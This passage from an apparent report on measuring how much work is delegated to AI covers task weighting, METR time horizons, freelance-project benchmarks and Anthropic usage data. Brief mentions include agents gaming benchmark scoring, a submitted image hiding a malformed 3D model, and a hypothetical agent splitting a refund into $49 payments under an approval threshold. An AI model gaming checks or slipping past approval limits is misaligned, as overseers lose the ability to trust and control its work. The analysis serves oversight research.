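| Equal | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |
| Frequency (each step happens once per claim) | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |
| Employees' minutes before AI | 19 ÷ 25 | 76% |
| Wages before AI, if a supervisor on double pay decided and paid | 19 ÷ 31 | 61% |
| Employees' minutes now | 0 ÷ 6 | 0% |
| Tokens | all ÷ all | 100% |

Minutes suit questions about workload, and wages suit questions about cost. The weights in the bottom two rows are useless for measuring delegation because they depend on who does the work. Weighting by employees' current minutes leaves out everything AI does, since employees now spend no time on those steps. Weighting by tokens leaves out employees' decisions, which use no tokens, so AI appears to do everything. Token counts are useful for comparing one use of AI with another, but not for comparing AI's work with people's.

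### Estimating time from how often people do a task

The most detailed attempt to replace equal weights is Bouquet and Sheffi's. It uses O\*NET's survey, which asks workers whether they do a task and, if so, how often. They turned the answers for 12,495 tasks into weights in three steps:

1. **Convert each answer into a number of times a year.** "Daily" becomes 260, for example, and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080. Workers who never do the task count as zero.
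2. **Average the numbers.** This gives the expected number of times a worker in the occupation does the task each year.
3. **Divide by the total for all the occupation's tasks.** The resulting task shares add up to 100%.

Farm labour contractors have seven tasks in the data. They supervise workers about 471 times a year, which is 24% of the total for all seven tasks, and direct and transport workers to their sites about 116 times, or 6%. With equal weights, each task would have 14%. Handing all the supervision to AI would raise S by 24 percentage points if tasks are weighted by frequency, and by 14 if they are weighted equally. Some of the frequency shares are rough. The estimate for paying wages, for example, is 17%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points.

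These are shares of time only if every task in an occupation takes equally long each time someone does it. O\*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi had to assume this. As a result, glancing at a gauge every hour counts 2,080 times a year, and writing an annual report counts once even if it takes a month.

Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explain 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares if non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% if they take five times as long. They regard this as good support for their method, partly because they think durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one. The gauge and the report differ in duration by far more than that. The test also applies the same multiplier to every non-routine task, so it doesn't cover differences among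 them. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare but lengthy work, which probably includes a good deal of planning.

They then compared working time with pay, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Tasks that AI could speed up with the help of additional software made up 42% of working time but 51% of wages, while unexposed tasks made up 43% of working time but only 34% of wages. The shares differ because better-paid occupations contain more of the tasks that AI could speed up with additional software. The comparison can't show which tasks within a job are worth more, because it divides each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to their share of working time, so an hour of a lawyer's photocopying is assigned the same pay as an hour of the lawyer's advice.

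O\*NET's importance ratings are not a good substitute for task shares, since a task can be important without taking much time. Bouquet and Sheffi used their task shares to measure how concentrated each occupation's work was in a few tasks, and found that wages were about 6% higher for each standard deviation increase in concentration. When they used importance ratings instead, wages were about 4% lower per standard deviation.

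Updating task shares while tracking delegation could also distort the results. If AI took over a task completely, workers in the next survey would report no longer doing it, and its weight would fall to zero. The measured share of delegated work could then fall because the task had been fully delegated. Keeping the weights from before AI arrived avoids this, although they will gradually become outdated as the job changes.

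### Checking a published figure

If a publisher reports a percentage of tasks without saying how many tasks there were or how much each one counted, the figure probably depends on how finely the work was divided. Words such as "fully", "mostly" and "at least" are signs of a cut-off. A headline count of workers or occupations above some threshold is another sign, and in that case the average score is worth looking for.

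A reader who knows only the number of units can still test how sensitive an equally weighted figure is to the way tasks are split. Suppose AI does 10 of an occupation's 20 tasks, so S is 50%. Splitting one of AI's tasks into five gives 14 out of 24, or 58%. Splitting one of the human tasks into five gives 10 out of 24, or 42%. Two occupations could therefore score 45% and 55% only because of how someone wrote their task lists. If AI does 500 of 1,000 tasks, splitting one task into five moves the figure by only 0.2 percentage points, though the figure could still be wrong if the list divides AI's work more finely than human work throughout.

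Readers with access to the data can merge the tasks into broader activities and recalculate S. If they add up the weights and average d within each activity, S should stay the same. If it changes, the original figure contains a cut-off or some weights don't add up. Readers can also try other weights. Mouchel and colleagues recommend that publishers do this themselves and report their main figures under each plausible alternative.

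## Testing AI on single tasks and on whole projects

Researchers who test what AI can do also have to decide where a task starts and ends, and their scores depend on that decision. Suppose an AI system gets each of the eight steps in a refund claim right 99% of the time. It would score 99% on a test of single steps but, if its mistakes fell at random, 92% on a test of whole claims, because about one claim in thirteen would contain a mistake.

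### From steps to whole tasks

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the result of one step doesn't affect the others, then:

chance that all n steps succeed = pⁿ

If an AI has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it has a 92% chance of completing eight steps without an error but only a 37% chance of completing a hundred. Raising the chance for each step to 99.9% would raise the chance of completing a hundred steps to 90%. On a test of single steps, the score would rise by less than one percentage point.

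The formula assumes that mistakes occur at random and are never corrected, but real work often breaks both assumptions. If a check catches nine in ten mistakes and the system retries each caught step once, with the same 99% chance of success, the share of steps that end up wrong falls from 1% to about 0.11%.

Mistakes can also cluster in a few projects. Suppose the system fails at every step of 1% of projects, perhaps because it can't open a certain type of file, and makes no mistakes in the rest. It still gets 99% of steps right, but it also completes 99% of projects correctly, however long they are.

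| Steps in the project | Independent mistakes | Independent mistakes, with a check and one retry | Clustered mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 8 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |

Retries help less when failures cluster on particular tasks, since a system that can't open a file will fail again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

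A check also adds less if the checker has the same weaknesses as the worker. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests on freelance projects in which one AI agent does the work and a second reviews it, repeating until the second approves it or the budget runs out. This improved the results, but when the center built an AI judge to score the finished projects, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its 3D model was malformed. A judge could only discover the flaw by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still poor at using.

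### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure of how large a task AI can complete is METR's *time horizon*. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent would succeed at a given rate. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own trial runs.
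2. **Run the AI.** The agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve to predict the agent's success from the human time: log-odds of success = β × log₂(h ÷ t). Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.
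4. **Read off the horizon.** When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the curve reaches 80%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope, β, at roughly 0.6 on its original tasks. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

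METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR described the long-run trend as a doubling every six or seven months.

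The full title of METR's November post adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", a difficulty that had been growing all year. In a January post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) stressed that its estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The human times for most of the longer tasks were only estimates. Later that month, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, which increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds much longer tasks.

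METR also needs a rule for where a task ends, since anyone could make a long task by joining short ones. It requires a task to be a coherent unit that nobody can easily split into independent parts. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long debugging job counts as a single task if each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

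### Task length, running time and authority

An eight-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and only usage records can show how long they run in practice. An employer also can't assume it is safe to hand over every task of up to eight hours, because the agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. METR notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths.

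Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Even METR's software tasks suit a newcomer with little background knowledge, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project might finish an equivalent task much faster.

Authority is separate from time horizon. In the refund example, an employee takes five minutes to decide a claim and used to take 19 minutes to do the steps that AI does in arrangement A. A system with a time horizon of ten minutes could have authority to approve refunds, while one with a horizon of a week could have none. METR's standard tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so the task writers have already made the planning decisions, and an agent can get a very long horizon without making any.

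METR acknowledges that very long horizons are ambiguous in a related way. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. METR's January task suite couldn't distinguish the two because none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person.

The November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff, who scored them, considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two kinds of task, but they are a reason not to assume that a week-long horizon in software also applies to deciding what work is worth doing.

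### Tests of bounded tasks

METR's tasks are mostly technical. OpenAI's GDPval covers professional work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience provide the human answers, and human raters compare them with the AI's work. In 2025, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. That result is several generations of models old, but the limits of the test's design still apply. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that does better on GDPval and similar tests to be more useful in practice, but point out that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. A high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole professional job.

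In a larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are testing AI on more than 10,000 O\*NET tasks that involve at least some text. They first had GPT-4 pick out tasks on which AI could cut the time needed by at least 10%. For each task, they wrote two concrete examples and gave each one to five AI models. People with experience of the job then scored the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 or more means the manager could use the answer without edits, even if it was only just good enough.

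The first results, from April 2026, cover over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations. About 60% of answers scored 7 or higher. Success depends heavily on the standard required. For a one-hour task, the fitted curves give roughly a 63% chance of an answer that is just good enough, 52% for one of average quality and 28% for a superior one. A July revision by Mertens and colleagues, with over 6,000 tasks and 60,000 evaluations, estimates that success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

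Longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI in this study. In the April results, making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% chance of success to about 52%. With METR's average slope, it would fall to about 17%. If the longer task had ten times as many independent steps, it would fall to 0.6%, so independent steps are evidently a poor model of these tasks. One possible reason is that some tasks take people a long time because they involve a lot of reading or writing, which needn't give an AI many more chances to make mistakes. Raters might also miss more mistakes in longer answers.

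### Tests of whole projects

The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered.

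Three evaluators compare the AI's result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

Part of this rise probably comes from changes to the test setup rather than better models. The early agents had $30 per project and no second agent to review their work. The newer ones had a reviewer and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The center reasonably made these changes to avoid understating what the models could do.

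The choice of weights matters here too. Scale AI reported at the launch that the agent completing 2.5% of the projects earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2% of the money, so weighting projects by price would have roughly halved its score.

Scoring whole projects also gives no credit for unfinished or flawed work. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and realistic pictures of it. Fable 5 did this much better than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional, and the center judged that the ring wouldn't pass as finished work. A test that scored each part of the project separately might have given Fable 5 most of the marks. The stricter score is more useful to a client who doesn't want to hire anyone, but a jeweller who could fix the prongs would learn more from the partial score.

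Project length explains little of the gap between 70% on text tasks and 16% on freelance projects. On the April curve from Mertens and colleagues, increasing task length from one hour to 11.5 hours lowers the chance of success by only about eight percentage points. In the RLI, success doesn't fall as human time rises, so the Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate time horizons from it. The gap is more likely due to the kind of work and the standard it has to meet. A freelance project may need several matching files made with specialist software, and has to be as good as a professional's work, whereas a text answer only has to be good enough to use. Researchers would have to score the same projects both whole and in parts to measure the effect of task boundaries separately.

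In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six newer models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Autonomy as the hardest task completed

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) try to put many such tests on a common scale. They collected 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) containing 72,342 tasks and sampled about 10,000. For each sampled task, GPT-5 read the instructions and picked every matching entry from two lists based on O\*NET, one covering occupations and their tasks and the other covering work activities. Two people checked 90 examples and agreed with GPT-5's choices about 90% of the time.

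The benchmarks mostly test programming, although computing and mathematical occupations make up only 7.6% of American employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, but Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of its work is digital. They suspect that researchers favour work with clear instructions and easily checked answers. An average score across the benchmarks would therefore mostly reflect programming, and would be little evidence of whether AI could take over a manager's decisions.

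To compare the difficulty of tasks, Wang and colleagues start from a record of an agent's clicks, typing and other actions. An AI model groups these into steps that each have a purpose, and then groups the steps into larger ones. Several clicks might become "switch between colour themes", which is then part of "edit layout and theme". A task's *complexity* is the number of steps it contains at the finest level of this hierarchy. They prefer this measure to human time, which varies with people's abilities, and to a count of raw actions, which varies with the agent's software. When they had an AI model compare the complexity of tasks at neighbouring levels, its answers matched the expected order in 82.6% of cases.

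They then define an agent's autonomy as the highest level of complexity at which it completes tasks from start to finish often enough:

autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

SR(k) is the success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is the success rate the user requires. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks at level 1, 85% at level 2, 70% at level 3 and 82% at level 4. If H is 80%, its autonomy is 4, even though it falls short at level 3. If H is 90%, its autonomy is 1. The dip at level 3 is plausible, because Wang and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble with some simpler tasks that involved finding information or working with other people. Anyone using the measure should look at the whole curve as well as the highest level.

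What Wang and colleagues call autonomy measures capability, not permission. The number of steps is also a poor guide to how much authority a task involves, since approving a refund might take one step and formatting a report might take ten.

The definition does help users decide how to delegate. If a task is too complex for an agent, Wang and colleagues recommend breaking it into simpler ones that the agent can do reliably. For example, a user could split a machine-learning program into parts and assign them one at a time. An agent with a low autonomy level could then do nearly all the work. If the user chooses the parts, the user still makes the planning decisions. But Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model could do the splitting, and AI would then do much of the planning too.

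### Chains of steps without a check between them

Employers also have a reason to do the opposite, since giving AI several neighbouring steps at once reduces the checking people have to do. In Demirer and colleagues' example, the data scientist checks only the draft report.

Checking only at the end of a chain of steps can save an employee time. Suppose AI does three steps and gets each right 90% of the time, independently. The employee catches every mistake and sends the work back until it is right. Checking after every step takes an average of 3 ÷ 0.9, or 3.3 checks. If the employee checks only at the end, all three steps are right 73% of the time, so the average is 1 ÷ 0.73, or 1.4 checks. Even if the final check took twice as long as checking a single step, the chain would still need less of the employee's time.

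The saving can lead an employer to give AI a step that a person does better. If the employee did the middle step, someone would have to check the AI's first step beforehand and its third step afterwards, which takes 2.2 checks on average in addition to the work itself. Based on a test of single steps, the employer might leave the middle step to the employee, but could still save money by giving AI all three. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that AI does more of the work when the steps it could do are next to each other.

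A chain can also transfer decisions that nobody meant to delegate. In the refund example, the AI system first classifies the claim, and that classification determines which policy applies. Suppose that, at first, an employee confirms whether the parcel was late or damaged before the system checks the policy. If the retailer later drops this confirmation, the system's classification takes effect immediately. An employee still approves or refuses the claim at the end, but may see only the policy for late parcels and never consider whether the parcel was damaged. The system's capability hasn't changed, and the delegated share, weighted by employees' minutes before AI, is still 76%.

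## Reading autonomy from usage records

Records of how the retailer's AI system is used might show that an employee had stopped confirming its classifications, which no test of the system would show. A company that provides an AI model can see what people ask for, how long the AI works before it stops, when people step in and which tools the AI uses. It can count these by conversation, session, turn or tool call, and the choice affects how much autonomy the AI appears to have. Anthropic has published figures for all four units, though only for its own models.

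### Conversations: automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, sorts whole conversations by how the user works with Claude. A conversation counts as *automation* if Claude does the task with little human involvement, and as *augmentation* if the user and Claude work on it together. Claude itself reads each conversation and assigns it to one of five patterns that Handa and colleagues define. The shares are the ones Anthropic (2025) published for the first sample.

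| Group | Pattern | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Asking Claude to format a document | 27.8% |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Pasting in a program's error messages until it runs | 14.8% |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Drafting a marketing strategy, then asking for concrete metrics | 31.3% |
| Augmentation | Learning | Asking how neural networks work | 23.3% |
| Augmentation | Validation | Asking Claude to check a database query the user wrote | 2.8% |

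Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart. In June 2026, Anthropic illustrated a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That is much like asking for concrete metrics in a marketing draft, which counts as task iteration, a form of augmentation. The two patterns made up 46% of the first sample, so a slightly different reading of the definitions could change the headline figure a lot.

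The shares also don't account for editing after the chat. Anthropic points out that if someone asks for a complete memo and then rewrites half of it, the conversation still counts as automation. Handa and colleagues therefore suspect that the true share of augmentation is higher than measured. The opposite error is also possible, since a user can exchange ten messages with Claude about a plan and accept every suggestion.

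Anthropic gives the following shares for 2025. They don't add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the five patterns. This probably also explains why the January figures are slightly lower than the ones first published.

| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

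In February 2026, augmentation reached 53%, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*.

The August figures attracted attention because automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. But Appel and colleagues had also switched to a newer Claude model to classify the conversations. When they reclassified the August conversations with the model used for March, automation fell from 49% to 45%. The newer classifier therefore accounts for four of the seven percentage points by which automation appeared to rise after March. With the older classifier, augmentation would probably still have been ahead.

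The fall in automation between August and November was also four points, and it too coincided with a change of classifier. Appel and colleagues call the effects of such changes modest and still see a slow trend towards automation over the year. They may be right, but we can't learn much from such small changes between one report and the next.

Reducing the shares to a single label makes the measure even more fragile. Demirer and colleagues use the Index's data to label each O\*NET task as automation or augmentation, whichever has the larger share. One task with 48.2% augmentation and 47.9% automation is labeled augmentation, but moving one in 500 of its conversations from augmentation to automation would reverse the label.

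Business records need even more careful interpretation. Many companies connect their own software to Claude through an *API*, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of this use as automation in August 2025, compared with about half of chat conversations. But each record contains only one prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. It leaves out any other back-and-forth between a person and the AI, so it is more likely to look as if the whole task was handed to the AI.

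Automation in the API data fell sharply in February 2026. PPC Land attributes the fall to how workflows are classified, which is more plausible than businesses suddenly taking work back from AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits programming work into small requests, and Anthropic's classifier labels each as a distinct task.

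### Turns and sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic can link requests in its own product and follow a whole session. Its February 2026 study of autonomy measured each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months and, according to Anthropic, almost every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The study is therefore good evidence that some people let Claude work for longer, but not that most users did.

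The 99.9th percentile of turn length is also sensitive to who is using the product. Suppose users complete a million turns in a week, and 1,000 of them last more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. If new users add another million short turns, the long turns make up only one in 2,000, and the 99.9th percentile falls even though nobody has started supervising Claude more closely. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suggests the growth in users as one possible reason for the decline, and another is that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

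The length of a turn also depends on the AI's speed. One version of Claude produces text two and a half times faster than the standard one, so it could do the same work with the same freedom in a much shorter turn. Dividing work among several AI agents at once has a similar effect.

More importantly for authority, a turn's length doesn't show why it ended. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons turns ended, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and in another 11% of cases to ask for approval before acting. An agent can therefore work for 40 minutes and still leave an important decision to the user, or decide to pay a refund and do so within 45 seconds. When users interrupted, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

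Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. This suggests that some of the limits on its autonomy come from the model itself. However, Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Approvals and interruptions show more directly what users do, but the two trends seem to conflict. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of Claude's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each action beforehand and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

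That is a reasonable explanation, but there are two others. One is that people who reached 750 sessions may have been unusually willing to let Claude run from the start, in which case part of the rise reflects who stayed rather than growing trust. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions would have required an average of about five a day.

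Longer turns could also explain the interruptions. A user who lets a turn run twice as long has twice as long to interrupt it. If the chance of an interruption is 5% in the first half and 5% in the second, it is nearly 10% for the whole turn, even if the user watches no more closely. Interruptions per hour of AI work would better measure how actively people supervise.

Among chat users in Anthropic's February 2026 sample, those who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine work with Claude over several messages, and less likely to hand over whole tasks. Experience goes with less delegation in chat but more automatic approval in another product. These findings are compatible, because a programmer can discuss a plan at length and then let Claude carry it out without approving each command.

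Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were granting more autonomy and getting better results. The evidence is suggestive, but the interventions are averaged over all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. A rise in short, easy sessions could have lowered the average even if people handled difficult work the same way as before.

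*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, or 86% of the total hours. But one person can run several agents at once, and an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, so this figure measures the agents' activity rather than their authority.

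Wilmers and colleagues also found, more usefully for an overseer, that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. A person can therefore be present throughout a session but have read only a fraction of the work.

### Individual tool calls

Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so for business customers it studied individual tool calls. It had Claude judge a random sample of 998,481 calls from their context, including the instructions and earlier conversation. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73%, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

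Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. When its staff checked Claude's judgements, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but that it sometimes found a human where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an AI system was moderating for a user's instruction. Anthropic can't see any review that takes place later in a customer's own software, so the 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the records. The true figure could be higher or lower.

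The share of calls that are irreversible depends on how many calls each job takes. Suppose every job an agent does consists of 124 searches and edits followed by one email to a customer. Only 0.8% of its calls would be irreversible, yet every job would end with an action nobody could undo. To judge how often AI takes such actions, an overseer would need the number per job as well as per call.

A sample of calls over-represents jobs with many steps, which can also distort the figure for human involvement. Suppose a programmer watches one programming job with 200 calls, while nobody watches 20 refund claims with ten calls each. Each type of work contributes 200 calls, so about half the calls in a random sample would come from a job with human involvement, although only one of the 21 jobs, or about 5%, had any. If the refund claims were supervised and the programming job was not, a sample of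 calls would understate human involvement instead.

Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic suggests two explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Either would mean that people supervise individual actions least in the work where an AI has the most choices to make. But a person could still review the finished compiler, which a study of single calls would miss.

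Isolated calls also can't show what a series of actions adds up to. In refund arrangement B, the AI system can pay claims under $50 without approval. Suppose it makes eight payments of $49 to the same customer. Each looks like a routine refund, but together they come to $392, which an employee is supposed to approve. Claude could notice this if the earlier payments appeared in the same conversation. If they were in separate requests, only a record that linked them by customer would reveal the problem.

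Averages can hide unusual deployments too. Anthropic had Claude score the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency without human direction scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic doesn't know whether the trades were real or simulated, and it recommends using the scores only for comparisons. It also leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, so if a single company gave an AI agent great authority over something important, the published results might not include it.

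### Rating autonomy by what the AI produces

How much a user delegates also depends on the task. "Translate this paragraph into French" counts as automation because it is a directive request, but Appel and colleagues point out that it requires few decisions from Claude. Claude has to make many more decisions to build a website from a short description. In January 2026 they added a separate autonomy rating, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), for how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude.

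A higher automation share does not always come with a higher autonomy rating. In November 2025, about three-quarters of API records counted as automation, compared with less than half of chat conversations, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Between then and February 2026, augmentation and average autonomy both rose slightly in chat, so someone who looked only at the automation share would have concluded that people were delegating a little less.

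In June 2026, Anthropic compared the autonomy rating across more than 30 kinds of output. Calculations, translations and answers to questions involved the least autonomy, while apps, games and presentations involved much more. It then compared Claude Code with its chat product and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. Claude Code's rating was higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown, and 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, came from people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code. The rest came from people using it for different kinds of output.

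The first effect is clear in blog posts and articles, because people ask for similar ones in each product. The median conversation that produced one in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code had a single human prompt.

Anthropic concludes that Claude Code's higher rating probably owes more to the product than to the model. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, 54% of the time, compared with 10% in chat and Cowork. But even among conversations using the less capable Sonnet, Claude Code's rating was 0.26 points higher.

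People who want to hand over a whole article may choose Claude Code for that reason, so moving a writer from chat to Claude Code might not have the same effect. A writer can also edit the finished file by hand, and those edits wouldn't appear in the count of prompts, just as the rewritten memo doesn't appear in the chat record.

### Separating delegation from task mix

An average can rise because people delegate more of the same work, or because they bring more of the work they already delegated. To separate these causes, a measurer uses the formula for the delegated share, with w as each kind of work's share of the total and d as the rate of delegation within it, and changes one set of numbers while holding the other constant. Suppose the retailer starts with arrangement B and later lets its AI system decide 40% of the larger claims, which have become more common in the meantime.

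| Claims | Number at first | AI decides | Number later | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 900 | 100% | 800 | 100% |
| $50 or more | 100 | 0% | 200 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 88% |

The overall rate has fallen by two points, although the system now has more authority. With the original mix of claims and the new rates, it would have decided 900 small claims and 40 large ones, or 94% of all claims. Greater delegation therefore raised the rate by four points, from 90% to 94%, and the new mix lowered it by six, from 94% to 88%.

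The order of the calculation affects the answer. With the new mix and the original rates, the system would have decided 80% of claims, so in this order the change in mix lowered the rate by ten points and delegation raised it by eight. Both orders are correct, but they give different results because handing over 40% of the larger claims has more effect when there are more of them. A report can include both results or average them, which here gives a six-point rise from delegation and an eight-point fall from the mix. Using the original mix every time is simpler for a long series, as long as it remains reasonably close to the current work.

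Appel and colleagues made a rougher check on their 2025 trend. They found that the rise in directive conversations, from 27% to 39% between January and August, occurred across a wide range of occupational categories, so a shift between categories can't fully explain it. The mix of tasks could still have changed within a category. Among programming tasks, for example, creating new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of all conversations while fixing errors declined. Even if every added conversation was directive, this growth would explain only 4.5 of the 12 percentage points.

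A finer check compares people within the same narrow task. Anthropic did this for success rates in its March 2026 report. Longer-standing users were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. Among people doing the same kind of task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap fell to about three points, so some of the original difference came from the tasks people chose. The same method would work for delegation, but it can't rule out differences among the people themselves. For example, experienced programmers may have signed up first.

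### How reliable are AI-made classifications?

Most of these figures depend on an AI model's judgement. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading most of the conversations, so they can't check a large sample by hand. For the autonomy rating and the other measures introduced with it, Appel and colleagues compared Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of chats that users had submitted with feedback. For business records, they used internal and artificial examples. They revised or dropped classifiers that performed badly, and aimed for "directional accuracy", meaning that higher scores should generally indicate more of the thing measured.

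By that standard, the finding that Claude Code has more autonomy than chat is more reliable than the exact gap of 0.37. Averaging also counts the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the higher step could involve far more consequential decisions.

Some labels can be compared with automatic records. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that more than 90% of those labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is good evidence for that label, though it doesn't show how many code-changing sessions received a different one. Labels for autonomy and for planning and execution decisions are harder to verify, because software can log that a file changed but not whose idea the change was.

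Errors that mostly go one way can be estimated and removed. Suppose Claude never misses a human who is involved, but wrongly finds one in a fraction e of the calls that have none. Then:

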